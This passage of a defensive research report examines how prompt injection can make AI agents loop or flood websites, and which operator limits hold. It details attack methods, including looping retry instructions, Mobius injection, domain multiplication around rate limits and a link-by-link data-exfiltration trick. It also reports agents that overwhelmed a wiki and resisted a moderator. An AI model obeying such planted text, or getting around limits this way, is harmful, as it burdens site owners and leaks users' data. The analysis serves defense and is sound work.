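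Each question causes only one extra visit, so the attack needs a very large audience. The popular blog that went down in the WordPress attack of 2014 was receiving hundreds of requests per second. To reach 500 per second, a custom GPT would have to answer 43 million questions a day, or 4.3 million if it opened ten pages for each question. With 10,000 users who each ask ten questions a day, it would cause 1.2 visits per second, or 12 if it opened ten pages. Most sites would handle 12 visits per second without trouble, though a small site that builds every page from a database might struggle.

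This attacker is also fairly easy to catch, because OpenAI stores the instructions on its servers. Tao and colleagues recommend scanning them for malicious content and continuing to monitor them, since a developer can change a GPT after publishing it. ChatGPT also displayed the domain name of a site that a GPT contacted, so an attentive user might have noticed a recipe assistant repeatedly visiting a local newspaper's site.

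### A page that many agents read

Planting text on a page that agents already visit saves the attacker the trouble of attracting users. The number of requests per second that reach the victim is then

R = N · p · k / 3,600,

where N is the number of agents that read the page in an hour, p is the share that do what the text wants, and k is the number of requests each of those sends to the victim.

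One experiment gives a rough idea of p. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 100 of the planted instructions it found on live websites by having 13 models summarize the pages containing them. When the models received a page as plain text, they obeyed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8%. When they received the page's HTML code, the overall rate was only 1.1%, partly because the code can reveal that text is hidden. However, a fifth of the HTML runs failed because the code was too long for the model.

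Suppose 1,000 agents an hour read the page as plain text, and each one that obeys opens 20 of the victim's pages. The 39 agents that obey would send a total of 780 requests an hour, or one every 4.6 seconds. Reaching 100 requests per second would take about 460,000 agents reading the page every hour.

The true share could be much higher or lower. The experiment tested whether an instruction changed a summary, not whether it made an agent fetch anything. Text that looks like a normal part of the task, like LoopTrap's, may also work on more agents than a blunt command. If half the readers opened all 20 links, 36,000 readers an hour would be enough. But agents from the same company might share stored copies of those 20 pages, and then most of the requests would never reach the victim.

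Whether the extra traffic does harm depends on the victim's spare capacity. Gu and colleagues write that an amplification factor alone does not determine whether an AI system fails, because unused capacity, existing limits and the build-up of waiting work also matter. The same is true of a website. A site that can build ten pages per second can handle nine requests per second. At 12 per second, it falls behind by two requests every second, so after five minutes 600 requests are waiting and a new visitor waits a minute for a page.

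### Messages that pass between agents

A hostile page can also exploit the way agents in a team pass tasks to each other. In an experiment from *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), an agent was supposed to read customer reviews before buying a product. The attacker used one site to get an agent to reveal its role in the team, then used another to instruct a second agent to hand its problem back to the first, supposedly to clear up a nonexistent survey. The agents delegated in a circle until they reached their iteration limit and the run crashed.

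The crash left the user without an answer, but it also ended the loop. The attack was not designed to send traffic to anyone else's website. The researchers assumed the attacker's text was already in place, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would come across it.

*Mobius Injection* (Liang et al., May 2026) describes a message that has no stopping condition. Each agent that receives it processes it, changes it and passes it on, so it keeps circulating. Liang et al. call the underlying weakness "semantic closure", meaning that a single piece of text can make the parts of an agent trigger each other repeatedly.

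They tested it on three agents similar to OpenClaw and three coding agents, using 12 different models. A single agent made up to 51 times as many calls as normal. When they attacked several agents together, the time within which 95% of requests finish (the 95th-percentile latency) rose by a factor of up to 229. At that factor, a latency of two seconds would become more than seven and a half minutes.

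An increase of 229 times in waiting time does not require 229 times as much traffic. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, response time is proportional to

1 / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the server's capacity in use. The 95th percentile grows in the same proportion as the average. At 50% of capacity, the expression equals 2, and at 99.8% it equals 500. Roughly doubling the load can thus make responses take 250 times as long. This may also be why the attack's effect grew faster than the number of poisoned agents. It means that the result for a given number of agents depends heavily on how busy the server already was, and a large provider with spare capacity might hardly notice the same attack.

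The attack can target particular agent environments or model providers, and Liang describes the harm as exhausted computing power across a network of agents. This fits Gu and colleagues' distinction between attacks that slow down AI models, which use up computing power, and classic flooding attacks, which use up network capacity. The attack would affect an ordinary website only if the repeated step included fetching its pages. Neither headline figure measures traffic to a website, because an agent can make 51 times as many calls to its model without opening a page.

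The researchers propose Agent Component Energy analysis as a defense. It treats the agent's components as a connected graph and looks for abnormal "energy" as a sign that they are repeatedly triggering each other. An advantage is that it doesn't depend on the wording of the message, which changes as it circulates. But research agents also have good reasons to repeat the same few steps, so the method would have to distinguish a long investigation from an attack.

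### What people have planted on real websites

Most of the instructions people have planted so far try to make a model's output useless. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found 15,387 instances, of which 8,894 (58%) aimed to disrupt AI systems, usually by telling the model to produce random or meaningless text. Some demanded so much text that the model would run out of context.

One template, found on 1,018 hosts, is meant to waste an operator's money by telling the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely. Nearly the same number of hosts, 1,017, sent instructions in a nonstandard HTTP header named X-LLM, so these may be largely the same sites, perhaps using the same software. HTTP headers are technical information that a server sends along with a page, so an instruction there would not reach an agent whose fetch tool passes on only the page's text. Even an agent that obeyed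 the template would produce output tokens rather than web requests.

Another template, with 1,262 instances on a single host, instructs the model to send its user to a different domain, which at most causes a visit when a user follows the advice. Another 598 instances are traps for identifying bots, and some of these instruct the agent to contact an outside address. They come closest to causing traffic elsewhere, but one request is enough to identify the agent. None of the study's categories covers flooding another website.

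The sites' own operators accounted for 78% of the instances of these instructions, while comments and other user contributions accounted for only 1.4%. The researchers looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on them, so the search would have missed a page that keeps an agent working without giving it a command, like the fictional parish registers in the apple example.

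Google published a similar search of the public web in April 2026. It found a page written to lure AI readers to a second page, which never finishes loading because it sends an endless stream of text. Google suggested that the page's author may have wanted to waste resources or cause timeouts, and classified the page as an attempt to keep AI agents away rather than a malicious attack.

Detections in its malicious category, which covered data theft and destructive commands, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the attempts were simple, and many looked like experiments or pranks. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated.

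By July, the security company Zscaler had found hidden text on some sites meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). An attacker who can control an agent may expect more profit from a payment than from a few dozen page requests.

### How much traffic agents already send

The most recent public figures come from DataDome, a cybersecurity firm that analyzes traffic to its customers' websites. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that requests from AI agents rose by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion, or about 3,100 per second across the firm's whole network. The total doesn't separate pages fetched for a waiting user from pages crawled for training or search, so it can't be used to estimate how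 much traffic users' questions cause.

DataDome gives separate figures for agentic browsers, which operate websites on a user's behalf. They made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. The cloud browser that ChatGPT uses made 27.4 million of the September requests. Meta's Muse made 19.5 million requests in its first nine days, an average of about 25 per second across all the websites in the network.

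The September figure is about 0.7% of the monthly average for all AI agents that quarter. It also represents far fewer tasks than requests. If DataDome counts every image and script, and each page takes 71 requests (the median for inner pages), the browsers opened about 820,000 pages. The browser figure also excludes user-triggered traffic from text-only fetch tools.

A site owner can get a better breakdown from their own logs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon use separate crawlers for training, search indexing and pages that users request. Browser-based agents may not identify themselves this way, so the count can miss them.

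The load on a website also depends on the type of page requested. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive functions such as login pages, payment systems and forms. A website usually can't answer these requests from a stored copy, so each one may take more work than serving an article.

### Agents that overwhelmed a site without an attacker

The clearest report of AI agents straining a website by themselves involves edits rather than fetches. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, September 2026) reports that OpenAI agents overwhelmed a small German wiki. They made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months and resisted a moderator's efforts to remove their posts.

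At 160 to 200 edits a day, the site received one edit every seven to nine minutes. Even if each edit took ten requests, the server would have received only about one or two requests per minute, so a limit on requests per second would have let all the edits through. The burden was on the moderator, who had to deal with them. A small site may therefore need to limit how much an agent can post as well as how much it can read.

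Townsend compares the agents' tactics with those used in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a breach, attackers get into a system rather than overload it, so that case doesn't show agents flooding a website.

### Why no attack has been confirmed

The flaw that Flesch reported in January 2025 came close to what an attacker would need, since it let an outsider make OpenAI's servers send requests to any website. But he demonstrated it with only 50 links, and the requests didn't depend on an agent's decisions.

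In June 2026, Katav (2026) wrote in *What Claude Mythos Means for DDoS Resilience* that there was no publicly documented and forensically confirmed case of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target, where AI was part of the tools or the coordination. Katav works for Red Button, a company that tests defenses against such attacks. His claim extends beyond fetch tools, since it would include an attacker who used a chatbot to write an ordinary flooding program. However, a simple script that abuses an AI company's fetcher might not count as using AI.

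Katav also rejects two supposed examples. The January 2025 attack on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices), not AI. An attack-for-hire service advertises "AI-based methods", but no independent evidence supports the claim. No attack that used AI agents to flood a website has been publicly confirmed since his article appeared.

Attackers may have easier methods. Katav describes the HTTP/2 Bomb, a flaw that researchers disclosed in June 2026. It let a single computer on a home connection use up tens of gigabytes of a server's memory within seconds, and an estimated 880,000 websites were potentially exposed. An attacker who could do that would have little reason to persuade thousands of agents to open a page. Agents become more attractive once websites have fixed such flaws, or if the attacker wants the traffic to come from a company that the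 victim is reluctant to block.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A website owner who sees a burst of requests from ChatGPT users cannot tell whether a planted page or sudden news coverage caused it. The logs may show the fetcher's name and the pages it requested, but not what the users asked or what the agents had read before.

The AI company can find this out more easily. It could check whether the conversations behind the burst had all opened the same page shortly beforehand, or whether a few accounts had started most of them. If the agents came from several companies, each company would see only part of the traffic, so they would have to compare records to recognize a common source.

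## Which limits on calls, depth and parallel work hold, and where do they leak?

An operator can't predict which page or tool an attacker will use to keep an agent busy, but the software around the model can limit the work in every run. Most agent software offers such limits, but each counts something different, such as turns, tool calls or sub-agents, and an attack can still grow in whatever the limit doesn't count.

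### The same kind of attack with and without a limit

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested coding agents in software that set no limit on steps. The agents had to find out why a test of a small to-do app failed. An attacker controlled the server behind the app and used its error message to tell the agent to rebuild a cache, rerun the test, expect further failures and not stop before a certain number of attempts.

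The attack counted as successful only if the agent made every attempt the attacker asked for. When the attacker asked for 100, the attack succeeded in 85% of runs across five models. In the Python version of the app, successful runs used 12 million tokens on average, about 2,000 times the 6,000 tokens of a normal run. One model, Codestral, raised the average by using 45 million, while the other four used between 2.7 and 4.9 million. When the attacker asked for 50 attempts, the average fell to 3.9 million, about a third of the average for 100. Halving the attempts cut token use by more than half because later attempts resend a longer history.

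The attack also worked on commercial products, though less reliably. It succeeded in 7 of 15 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and in 12 of 15 runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Yu and colleagues limited how many calls an agent could make. In the attack that raised an agent's calls from 5 to 200, the agent's task was to create a channel in a team's chat program and post a message there. The attacker also asked it to confirm that the staff directory had finished updating, while new updates kept arriving. In all three runs, the agent stopped only because it reached the call limit. It had created the channel and posted the message each time, so a user would have seen a completed task.

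The limit of 200 didn't prevent this attack. A limit of 20 wouldn't have either, but it would have cut the number of calls to about a tenth. The operator chose how long this run lasted, whereas in Fu and colleagues' experiment the attacker did.

### What the products count

The table lists settings in several widely used products. The default for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, comes from a copy of the version 0.6.0 reference on Tessl. The value for LangGraph, another such kit, comes from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026). The other rows follow the makers' own documentation: Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and *網頁擷取工具* (the Chinese version of the page on its fetch tool), and pages by OpenAI and OpenClaw.

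| Product | What the limit counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Turns that use tools | No limit |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Turns | 10 |
| LangGraph | Steps of the program ("supersteps") | 25 |
| Anthropic's fetch tool | Fetches while answering one message | No limit |
| OpenAI's API | Calls to all built-in tools in one response | Optional setting |
| OpenClaw | Levels of sub-agents | 5 |
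| OpenClaw | Active sub-agents per agent | 5 |
| OpenClaw | Running time of a sub-agent | 900 seconds |

The names of these settings can mislead. LangGraph's "recursion limit" counts steps, not depth. In a simple agent, each round takes two steps, one to call the model and one to run the tools it requested, so 25 steps allow about 12 rounds. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a "turn" is one round of the loop, but in the documentation of its fetch tool, a "turn" is the whole answer to a message. A limit of ten fetches per turn could mean ten for the whole answer or ten in every round.

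### Turns

A limit on turns is easy to enforce because the software only has to count its calls to the model. But the model may issue several tool calls in one turn. *maxIterations*, the documentation for the turn limit in TanStack's open-source tools for web developers, warns about this and recommends a separate check to limit tool calls. Anthropic's research system can reach a fan-out of 15, at which ten turns could include 150 fetches.

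The gap between the limit and the number of requests can be much larger. Yu and colleagues ran one test in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing short programs. An agent with Claude Sonnet 5 was limited to 60 interactions but sent about 2,700 requests to the apps, or 45 per interaction. It normally needed 29 requests for the whole task. When a model made roughly one call per turn, the turn limit worked almost like a call limit. One such agent, limited to 40 turns, made 42 calls.

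The turn count can also start over. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a user can send more messages while the agent is working. If the agent reaches its turn limit while a message is waiting, the software starts a new count for that message. A malicious user could therefore get more turns by sending several messages in quick succession.

### Tool calls

Limiting the total number of tool calls avoids the problem of parallel calls. OpenAI's setting covers all built-in tools together, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by switching tools. However, the count restarts with each response that a program requests, and tools added by the developer need their own counter.

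Operators should also test whether the setting works. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported setting the limit to five and often seeing more than 100 completed searches from a deep research model. A single post doesn't show how common the problem was or whether it still exists, but an easy test is to set the limit to two, ask a question that requires ten searches, and count how many the model completes.

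Anthropic's limit for its fetch tool includes failed fetches, so a page full of dead links can't be used to get around it. But an answer can exceed the limit if it pauses partway. When a long answer reaches a separate internal limit on Anthropic's servers, they return it unfinished, and the operator's program can send it back to continue. Fetches from before the pause normally still count. In newer versions of the tool, however, Claude by default fetches pages from within short programs that filter out irrelevant text, and fetches made this way before a pause don't count afterward. With a limit of 10, an answer that pauses four times could include 50 fetches.

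Anthropic's *Server tools* advises developers to cap continuations, as they would for any retry loop. Developers can also turn off fetching from within programs, so that earlier fetches keep counting toward the limit. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, turns the fetch tool on by default but doesn't offer this limit.

Even an accurate count of calls can understate the number of requests. The open-source agent that fetched every address on a list would have stayed within any limit on calls, because the whole list was one call. A single call that opens a page in a real browser can also cause dozens of requests. A limit meant to bound traffic has to count requests in the component that sends them.

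### Depth

A depth limit keeps sub-agents from starting further sub-agents without end. Claude Code's sub-agents couldn't start any of their own until June 9, 2026, when Anthropic allowed up to five levels, according to claudefa.st, a website about the product. OpenClaw has the same default.

If each agent can start five sub-agents, five levels allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents, while two levels allow only 30. OpenClaw lets operators reduce the depth, and one or two levels should be enough for most research questions.

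The limit itself is hard to evade because OpenClaw doesn't give agents at the lowest level the tool for starting others, and a hostile page can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar approach in the coding agent OpenDev, which shows each sub-agent only the tools on its own list.

Depth is harder to track when it counts links. Suppose an operator forbids following links more than two levels from a search result. A hostile page at the second level can mention the title of another page, and the agent may search for it. That page is now a search result, so the count starts over. A sub-agent may also report ten addresses to its parent, which opens them as if it had found them itself. To prevent this, the software would have to record where each address came from and include that in the sub-agent's report.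 Even that may not help with the page found by search, since the agent can find the same page without having read the hostile one.

A depth limit also does not stop a wide, shallow attack. If a page lists 60 addresses on a victim's website, a tool can request all of them by following links only one level deep.

### Parallel work

A limit on parallel work lowers the peak but not the total. OpenClaw allows an agent five active sub-agents, but when one finishes, the agent can start another. Likewise, a tool that sends at most five fetches at a time can still send thousands in an hour.

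It also matters whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole system. OpenClaw has a second limit of eight runs at a time. One page of its documentation describes this as a global cap, while another describes it as a separate allowance for each agent that starts others. The two pages may refer to different versions.

Under the global cap, at most eight sub-agents run at once, however many are waiting. If each agent instead has its own limit of five, the main agent can run five sub-agents, and each of those can run five more. Two levels are then enough for 30 sub-agents to run at once without any agent exceeding its limit.

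### Elapsed time

A time limit ends the wait when a tool never replies. Limits on turns and calls don't, because the agent is stuck in one turn and one call, so neither count increases. Tools can also hang without an attacker. Iannillo and colleagues collected failure reports from 1,774 public projects for MCP servers, and in about 8% of the failures they classified, the tool gave no response. In their own experiments, they limited the number of rounds and also ended every task after 3,000 seconds.

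However, time is a poor measure of work. An agent that runs five one-second fetches in parallel can send 4,500 requests in 900 seconds, while a slow server can use up all that time with a single request.

Running time can also exceed the limit. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the agents had 900 seconds, but recorded times for three of the four models reached about 1,200 seconds, including the time the test software took to handle the timeout. Requests the agent has already sent may also reach a website after the run ends.

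Time limits set for each sub-agent can also add up. If an agent starts four sub-agents one after another and each may run for 900 seconds, together they can take an hour. It is safer to set one end time for the whole request, such as 2:15 p.m., and pass it to every sub-agent, so that one starting at 2:10 has five minutes.

### One budget for all agents

Suppose an operator allows 20 fetches per agent. A main agent and its ten sub-agents can then make 11 × 20 = 220 fetches. If each sub-agent starts ten more, there are 111 agents, which can make 2,220 fetches. If all the agents share one budget of 20, the maximum is 20 in both cases.

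Amplification can happen without an attacker, as Anthropic found in 2025 when early versions of its research system started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. At 20 fetches per agent, including the lead agent, such a run could have made 1,020 fetches.

Anthropic responded with guidelines in the prompts. That is a reasonable remedy for accidents, where nothing prompts the model to disregard them. But a hostile page can include text that does, such as a statement that this question needs more checking than usual. A shared budget would hold in both cases.

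Anthropic's Agent SDK already has a shared spending cap. What sub-agents spend counts toward it, and once the agents reach it, they can't start more sub-agents, and the SDK stops those still running in the background. The SDK has no equivalent cap on fetches, but developers can run their own code before each tool call and block the call, so they could add a shared fetch counter there.

Such a budget could work as follows:

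1. When a user's request arrives, the software sets a number of web requests, such as 20, and an end time.
2. Before sending each web request, it checks the remaining budget and subtracts one. It does both in a single operation that no other agent can interrupt. If nothing is left, it doesn't send the request.
3. It subtracts another one before following a redirect or trying again. It gives no refund for a failed request, since the website may have received it.
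4. When an agent starts a sub-agent, it hands over part of its own remaining budget. The sub-agent returns whatever it hasn't used.
5. When the budget or the time is almost gone, the software takes away the tools for searching, fetching and delegating, and asks the model to answer with what it has found.

The second step prevents the problem that Khan reproduced with money, in which agents working in parallel all spend the same remaining budget. Reserving is simpler with web requests than with money, because each request counts as exactly one unit, so the software doesn't have to estimate.

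In the following example, a main agent and three sub-agents share 20 requests:

| Event | Sent so far | Left to the main agent | Left to the sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The main agent opens three pages | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| It gives three sub-agents five requests each | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| The first opens two pages, one of which redirects | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| The second follows a hostile page's links until it has nothing left | 11 | 2 | 7 |
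| The third opens one page, which loads on the third attempt | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| The sub-agents return what they haven't used | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The three numbers in each row add up to 20. The hostile page used up five requests, and the main agent still has six to check the results. If the sub-agents had shared a common pool instead, the second sub-agent could have used all the remaining requests.

Fixed shares can also be too small to be useful. If ten sub-agents share a budget of 20 requests, each gets at most two, which is hardly enough to research anything. An operator has to choose between fewer sub-agents and a larger budget, and a larger budget also lets an attack make more requests.

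A budget of this kind covers only one user request, so the operator still needs a limit per user, as with spending caps.

### Retries and redirects

Many programs for fetching pages automatically follow redirects and repeat failed requests. A counter in the agent's loop then counts one call while the website receives several requests. The operator can turn this off or put the counter in the fetching program.

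Most retries may be useless. In the GitHub reports that Iannillo and colleagues used to model failures, 91% of failures were permanent, meaning that they recurred on every call until somebody fixed the cause. They note that such reports overrepresent lasting failures, since people are less likely to report a problem that goes away, and the data come from MCP servers, not websites. Still, one retry seems a sensible default, and an agent that gets the same error twice can usually try another source.

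### Ending with a partial answer

A limit can hurt users if the agent loses its work on reaching it. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, exceeding the maximum number of turns causes an error instead of a final answer. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a developer couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result after this error, and continuing for one more round produced the same error.

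An attacker could create a page that makes the agent reach its limit. The operator would then pay for the full run, and the user would get nothing. The user might ask again, and the agent might open the same page.

Refusing further tool calls isn't enough, because the model may keep attempting them. According to Anthropic, when the software denies Claude a tool, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Each new approach requires another model call, which the operator pays for, so the last step of the algorithm removes the tools. The software should also reserve enough tokens and time for the final answer, or the agent may gather good material and be unable to write it up.

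Bui makes this a general principle for OpenDev, which should keep working in a reduced form as it runs out of tokens or turns. A research agent could similarly answer from the 14 pages it has read and list the sources it didn't get to, so the user can decide whether to continue.

### Detecting loops

Software can also stop some attacks before they use up the budget, for example by looking for repeated calls. The program computes a fingerprint for each call, a short code derived from the tool's name and the details of the request, so identical calls get the same fingerprint. If a fingerprint appears, say, three times among the last 20 calls, the program warns the model or ends the run.

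A check for repeated calls has to compare each call with more than the previous one. Lee and colleagues' tools sent agents from one tool to the next and back to the start, so no call was the same as the one before it. A list of the last 20 fingerprints would reveal a loop of up to nine steps, because the first call would appear for the third time by the 19th call, but longer loops need a longer list.

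This method would probably have stopped the attack in *CARI* early if the agent wrote its commands the same way each time. It would also have caught the staff directory attack. In a shorter version of that test, 36 of the agent's 40 calls were identical status checks.

But some harmless tasks also repeat calls, such as checking whether a file has finished uploading. One option is to include the tool's reply in the fingerprint, so that only a repeated call with the same result counts as a loop. With the staff directory, this could have let the attack through, because the reply included the number of remaining updates and a version number, both of which could change between checks.

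Yu and colleagues' control experiments show that a loop is hard to tell from a wait. When the updates stopped after ten, the agent finished normally after 37 calls, but 33 of those were status checks, and a strict detector would have interrupted it. When the tool reported only on the updates that were pending at the first check, the agent finished after 22 calls even though new updates kept arriving. Giving the agent a fixed target can therefore end some loops without a detector. Making the agent wait longer between checks would also reduce the number of checks it needs.

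A fingerprint detector completely misses a stream of new addresses. In a maze of generated pages, the agent never requests the same page twice, so every fingerprint is new. The detector would miss the parish registers in the apple example for the same reason.

The detector could instead raise an alarm after the agent fetches 30 pages from the same website. That would catch a simple maze, but it would also flag an agent reading a long technical manual, and an attacker could avoid it by spreading the maze over several domains. The detector could also check whether the agent is still finding new information, but each register does contain something new, even though the attacker made it up. Loop detection can save money on crude attacks, but only the total budget stops an attack that keeps changing.

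### Why the limit must be outside the model

An operator could instead tell the model when to stop. Fu and colleagues tested two such instructions against their ten attacks, most of which aimed to steal data or change files. One of them, a general warning about misleading error messages, did little, and the attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini.

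A detailed list of forbidden actions worked much better, reducing the overall success rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. It also stopped the retry attack in every run without interfering with a harmless task of the same kind. This is good evidence that an instruction can stop an attack the operator already knows about.

However, the list also interfered with harmless tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 20.7% of the harmless versions across all ten types of task. The researchers also didn't try rewording the retry attack to get around the list. When they reworded three other attacks that Codex and Claude Code had mostly resisted without the list, success rates rose from 0–13% to 33–73%.

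Some attacks also contain nothing that would look suspicious to the model. Yu and colleagues' status tool returned accurate information, and asking an agent to confirm that an update has finished is an ordinary request. Four commonly used kinds of scanner and a review by a language model flagged none of the 22 tools they checked. The harm came from combining the tool with the request while the updates continued.

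A limit enforced by a counter outside the model doesn't depend on recognizing an attack or judging whether a reason for continuing is convincing. Having a second model check every call can't replace the counter, because an attacker can make those checks slow and expensive too.

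## Which limits protect the websites that are fetched?

A thousand tasks can each stay within the earlier example's budget of 20 requests and still send one small website 20,000 requests in a minute. To protect the website, the operator has to count requests by destination as well as by task.

### One limit per website, shared by all users

The component that sends the requests can keep this count. Suppose it issues two permits per second for each website, keeps at most ten unused ones in reserve and spends one on every request. In t seconds, the website can then receive at most

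10 + 2t

requests. The thousand tasks could send 130 requests in a minute instead of 20,000. Thanks to the reserve, an agent that opens a handful of pages at once would rarely have to wait.

A limit on requests to a website has to count the requests from all the operator's machines together. Google designs its crawlers and fetchers to run on thousands of machines at once, in many data centers. If 1,000 machines each allowed two requests per second, the website could receive 2,000 per second. The operator could have every machine check a shared record before each fetch, or could assign each website to a single machine.

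An attacker can use up a shared limit on requests to a newspaper's website, which keeps other users' agents from reading it. Serving accounts in turn helps if the attacker has only a few accounts. It doesn't help if a planted page makes innocent users' agents send the requests, because the requests then come from many accounts.

### Connections and overload signals

The operator usually doesn't know how much traffic a website can handle. A cap on simultaneous connections helps because the request rate falls when the website slows down. With at most C connections and S seconds per page, the website receives at most C / S requests per second. Four connections allow 20 requests per second to a site that answers in 0.2 seconds, but only two per second once it takes two seconds. However, four pages that take a lot of work to generate may fully occupy a very small server, so the rate limit is still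 needed.

A server can also report that it is overloaded by returning HTTP status code 429 ("too many requests") or 503 ("service unavailable"), and it can specify how long to wait. The fetcher should then pause every task's requests to that site. If only the agent that received the error pauses, a thousand agents will each send a request to the overloaded server before they have all stopped. The tasks should also resume at different times so that the burst of requests doesn't repeat.

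Anthropic's documentation for its fetch tool lists an error for exceeding a rate limit, but doesn't specify whether the limit is per website or per customer. After this error, Claude may try another source, which reduces the load on the first website but could move the traffic to a second one.

### Stored copies

If 1,000 agents request the same article within an hour, a shared cache needs to fetch it only once, while a separate cache for each conversation would mean 1,000 fetches. Even a shared cache can send duplicate requests to the website if all the agents request the article within the same second, before the first copy has arrived. The software should make the later requests wait for that copy instead of sending them to the website.

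Anthropic's fetch tool uses its cache by default, but newer versions let developers turn it off. Anthropic recommends doing so only when a user explicitly asks for the latest content or the source changes quickly. An attacker with a developer account could turn the cache off for every fetch, so the limit per website has to apply regardless of the developer's settings.

Operators can also share copies of fetched pages between products. If a site allows both OpenAI's search crawler and its training crawler, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes.

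### When six links lead to one server

Removing duplicates is harder than it sounds, as the 50 different links in the ChatGPT flaw of January 2025 showed. Suppose a hostile list contains six links that all lead to one museum's server:

1. The usual address of a page about pears
2. The same address with a meaningless parameter added
3. The same address with a different meaningless parameter
4. The phone version of the page, on a subdomain
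5. The same page under the museum's old domain name
6. A short link from another company that redirects to the usual address

The operator allows two requests per group each minute. The number that reach the museum depends on how the software forms the groups:

| Requests count as one group if they share | Requests that reach the museum |
|---|---|
| The exact address | 6 |
| The domain in the original link | 4 |
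| The domain, checked again after a redirect | 3 |
| The network address, checked again after a redirect | 2 |

Deleting parameters before comparing addresses would identify the second and third links as duplicates, but on many sites a parameter selects the article, so different articles would also look like duplicates. The software could compare the pages themselves, but only after the museum's website had served them.

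A larger problem with grouping by domain is that an attacker can register 1,000 domain names and point them all at the victim's server. With a limit of two requests per second per domain, the server could still receive 2,000 per second. It might answer unfamiliar names with a short error page, but it would still have to handle the connections.

The fetcher can tell from the network address that these domains lead to the same server. It has to count requests by the address it actually connects to. If it looks up the name once for the check and again for the fetch, the attacker can change the answer in between.

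But network addresses don't correspond one to one with websites either. A large site may have several addresses, and a shared host may put hundreds of sites behind a single address. If 500 sites share an address and an allowance of two requests per second, each gets an average of one request every 250 seconds. An attack on one of them could use up the allowance for the other 499. Content delivery networks cause the same problem, because the fetcher connects to the delivery network's address instead of the address of the site's own server.

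A reasonable compromise is to allow, for example, two requests per second to each site and 20 to each network address. The tool would then send at most 20 requests per second to the address behind the attacker's 1,000 domains. An attack on one site under its usual name would use two of the 20 and leave 18 for other sites at the same address. But 20 per second could be too much for a weak server that hosts a single site, so the operator might allow 20 only for known shared hosts.

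Deciding what counts as one site takes some care. On many blogging platforms, each blog has its own subdomain, so a fetcher that groups pages by the platform's domain would treat thousands of blogs as one site. Browsers tell customers' sites apart using the Public Suffix List, which includes such domains, and a fetcher can use it too.

### The gap in Anthropic's rule on addresses

The operator can also restrict which addresses an agent may open. Under Anthropic's original rule, an agent could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, including links on fetched pages.

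According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, Ayush Paul published a way around this rule on July 9, 2026. He built a website for a fake coffee shop that got Claude to spell out facts about its user by following links, one letter at a time. Each page supplied the links for the next letter, so Claude didn't have to construct an address. The links it chose revealed the facts to Paul's server.

Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude-User, which made the attack harder to spot. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

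The change evidently applies to Claude's chat app but not to every product built with the tool. According to later Anthropic documentation, which already uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, developers' agents can still follow links from fetched pages by default. Developers can turn this off and still accept addresses from search results.

### What the rule does against amplification

Amplification, unlike data theft, needs only existing pages, so a planted list of 60 of a victim's pages satisfied Anthropic's original rule.

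The July change, made to fix a data leak, blocks that list unless the same addresses also appear in the user's message or in search results. It also reduces the earlier crawl of 1,111 pages to the first page, so it limits amplification more than the original rule did.

A malicious user can still put 60 addresses in a message. Willison (2025) points out that in many applications, the "user message" also contains untrusted text that the developer's program has inserted. An email assistant that inserts incoming mail this way can open any address a stranger sends.

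Results from the developer's own tools also count as a permitted source of addresses. A tool that runs code returns whatever the code prints, including addresses that Claude wrote itself. An agent could print a thousand variations of one address and then fetch them all. Anthropic lets developers exclude such a tool from the permitted sources.

Searching for titles mentioned on a hostile page gets around this rule, just as it gets around a depth limit, but only for pages that the search engine has indexed.

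OpenAI uses a different test, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). An agent may automatically open an exact address only if an independent web index has already recorded it. The crawler that builds this index has no access to users' conversations. If the address is not in the index, OpenAI tells the agent to try another website or asks the user to confirm. The protection also covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and deep research, according to *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

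In the museum example, this test would probably reject the two links with meaningless parameters, since no crawler is likely to have seen them. It would also stop an agent from following links into newly generated maze pages. But the museum's ordinary pages would pass, and an attacker could still send agents to any of a newspaper's 100,000 indexed articles. The test was designed to prevent leaks and does not limit how often agents visit a site.

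### Allow-lists and Lockdown Mode

A domain allow-list protects every website that isn't on it. If a company's support agent can open only the company's own manuals, an attacker can't use it to flood other websites with requests. Such a list is less practical for a research agent, because its operator can't predict which sites the agent will need.

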